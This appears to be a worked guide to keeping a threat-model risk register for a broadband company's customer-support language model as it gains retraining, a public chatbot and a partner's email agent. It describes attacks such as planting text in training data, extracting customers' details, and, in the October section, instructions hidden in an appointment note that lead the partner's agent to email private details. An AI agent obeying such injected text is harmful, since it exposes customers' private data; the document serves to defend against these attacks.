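A risk register lists threats with their scores and the decisions about them. The broadband company rates each threat's likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings to get its score. The company must act before release on threats that score 10 or more, must give those that score 5 to 9 an owner and a review date, and can accept anything lower. The scores below are illustrative.

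| Threat | Likelihood × harm | Reason | Decision | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: a user gets customers' details out of the model | 2 × 2 = 4 | Support staff can already open the conversations | Accept | 4 |
| Planting: someone adds text that changes the model's answers | 2 × 3 = 6 | Customers wrote the conversations before the project existed, and staff check the replies | Review in six months | 6 |
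| Theft: an outsider steals the training copy or the weights | 2 × 5 = 10 | The conversations include addresses and payment problems | Encrypt the weights and delete the training copy after use | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Unexpected use: customers would object to the purpose | 1 × 3 = 3 | The privacy notice covers helping support staff | Accept | 3 |

This is a reasonable analysis of the January system. It depends on the five assumptions listed earlier, and the next three changes break all of them.

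Multiplying the ratings is crude. A rare disaster (1 × 5) and a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) get the same score, so the register should always show both ratings. The scores are useful for seeing what changed and why, but a score of 20 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10.

### April: quarterly retraining

The company now retrains from the base model every quarter on the original conversations plus about 30,000 new ones. The assumption that it trains only once no longer holds, so triage leads to a partial review.

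| Threat | Previous score | Score with existing controls | Decision | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | No change, because the users are the same | 4 |
| Planting | 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Hold and sample each new batch, and limit each account to five conversations | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Theft | 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Allow only the training software to open the stored copy | 1 × 5 = 5 |
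| Unexpected use | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | No change | 3 |
| Version comparison (new): someone compares two versions to learn what a customer wrote | None | 1 × 4 = 4 | Accept while only engineers can use old versions | 4 |

Theft returns to its original score because the company can no longer use one of January's controls, which was to delete the training copy. Quarterly retraining requires it to keep a copy. A team that only looked for new threats would miss this.

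Attackers are more likely to plant text now that any customer can write to support and expect the text to reach the next model. Sampling the new batch of 30,000 conversations separately requires far less reading than sampling the full 430,000. If reviewers recognise planted text when they see it, they would have to read about 360 conversations from the new batch to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 planted ones, compared with about 5,150 from the full set. With the limit of five conversations per account, an attacker would also need 50 accounts to submit 250 in one quarter.

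The new conversations include replies that the model drafted and staff sent. The company labels these replies and leaves them out of training so the model does not learn to repeat its own mistakes. The retraining runs in July and October follow the same procedure and need only a short partial review, unless a test fails.

### July: a chatbot for customers

The product team proposes letting customers use the model that staff already use. This needs a full review because it breaks the assumptions about who can query the model and who checks its replies, and because the privacy notice covers only help for support staff.

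| Threat | Previous score | Score with existing controls | Decision | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 4 | 4 × 5 = 20 | Use a separate model that never trained on real conversations | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Planting | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Keep chatbot logs out of training | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Theft | 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | No change | 5 |
| Unexpected use | 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Use the separate model, and update the privacy notice | 1 × 3 = 3 |
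| Version comparison | 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Use the separate model | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| False statements (new): the chatbot invents a fact about a customer | None | 4 × 4 = 16 | Take account facts only from the customer's record, and pass disputes to staff | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Extraction rises from 4 to 20 although the weights are identical. Support staff could already read the conversations, so they gained little by extracting them, whereas a stranger could learn where a customer lives and whether they are in debt. As a quick test, the company can use the NSA guidance that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. If the company applies this to training data as well, answers from a model trained on confidential conversations are confidential too, and a public chatbot should not give them.

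The company considered three ways to prevent extraction.

| Option | Can the company apply it? | Illustrative score afterwards | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter personal details out of the answers | Yes | 3 × 5 = 15 | Misses details that do not look personal |
| Retrain with differential privacy | Yes, because it controls the training | 2 × 5 = 10 | Less accurate answers, and a privacy budget that every retraining uses up |
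| Fine-tune on invented conversations, and retrieve only the logged-in customer's record | Yes, if staff have time to write them | 1 × 5 = 5 | Less knowledge of unusual faults |

Only the third option brings the score below 10, and it also deals with version comparison and most of the problem of unexpected use. The company records a new assumption, owned by the support manager, that people write the invented conversations, because the internal model could repeat real customers' details if it wrote them. The likelihood of extraction stays at 1 because a fault in the login system could still show one customer another's record.

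False statements remain at 8. The company cannot completely stop the chatbot from inventing facts, so the register lists the remaining gap, its owner and a review in October.

### October: a partner's agent

The partner installs broadband equipment in customers' homes. Its agent will query the chatbot about appointments and email customers about them. The assumption that the model can only suggest text no longer holds, because the agent can act on the chatbot's answers without a person reading them.

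| Threat | Previous score | Score with existing controls | Decision | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Let the agent see only the time and address of its current job | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Planting | 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Keep replies to the agent's emails out of training | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Theft | 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | No change | 5 |
| Unexpected use | 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Ban the partner from training on the data, and limit its logs to 30 days | 2 × 4 = 8 |
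| Version comparison | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | No change | 4 |
| False statements | 8 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Use fixed email templates | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Misdirected email (new): hidden instructions make the agent send out private details | None | 4 × 5 = 20 | Send email only through the company's own mail service, to the address on the account | 2 × 3 = 6 |

An attacker could cause a misdirected email without breaking into anything. If a customer types an instruction into an appointment note and the chatbot repeats the note in its answer, the agent reads that answer as part of its input. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe this kind of link, in which one agent's output becomes another's context. They also point out that someone who can rewrite a tool's description can add text to a model's input, so the company should check who can edit the descriptions the agent reads.

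The product team first suggested telling the agent to ignore suspicious instructions. The partner controls the agent's prompts and could change them at any time, so the company could not rely on that instruction. The company does control its own mail service, which accepts only the fixed templates and addresses on the customer's account. The partner wanted the agent to write its own emails, and the company refused.

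The planting threat shows why the history is useful. Customers will reply to the agent's emails, and those replies will enter the support system as ordinary conversations. Without the decision in the table, the replies would become training data in January. An analyst who looked only at the October connection would have no reason to think about a training run three months later. The company also adds the partner's logs to its list of what outsiders hold, because the 30-day limit is a promise it cannot fully check.

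If the company had kept the January register and reviewed it a year later, the register would still have listed four threats at the start of October, with no score above 6. The year's five changes (three retraining runs, the chatbot and the agent) would have waited a total of 27 months for review, so an average of 2.25 changes would have been unreviewed during the year. The formula gives 2.5 because it assumes that the changes are evenly spread. More seriously, customers would have been able to spend six months querying a model trained on other people's conversations.

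### How to spot a poor analysis

A reviewer can often find weaknesses without being an expert in machine learning, by checking whether the reasons support the scores. These entries would all deserve a challenge:

| Entry in the register | Problem | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| July: "Extraction is still 4 because the model has not changed" | The users have changed | A new list of who can query the model, and a new score for harm |
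| April: "Planting falls from 12 to 6 because we review the data" | No evidence that the control works | The number of conversations that reviewers read, and what they found |
| October: "Differential privacy reduces misdirected email to 5" | The control does not address the cause | A control on what the agent can send, and to whom |
| October: "We told the partner's agent to be careful" | The company does not control the agent | A test of the company's own mail service |
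| July: "All assumptions renewed", with January's access list as evidence | Nobody has checked again | A current access list |

If many scores in the register sit just below the threshold for action, someone may have made the decisions first and then chosen scores to fit them. Harm ratings that fall after every decision are also suspicious, because most controls make an event less likely without reducing the harm it would cause. A threat that disappears between versions should have a closing entry that gives the reason.

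To find changes that nobody entered in the register, the reviewer should pick changes from other records, such as the deployment log, the access system and signed contracts, and look for each one in the threat model. If a fifth of all changes are missing, a random sample of five has about a 67% chance of including at least one missing change, and a sample of ten about 89%.

The reviewer can also ask a second analyst to score a few threats using only the written reasons, not the original scores. If one analyst rates a threat's likelihood as 2 and the other rates it as 4, the register probably leaves out something the first analyst knew or assumed.
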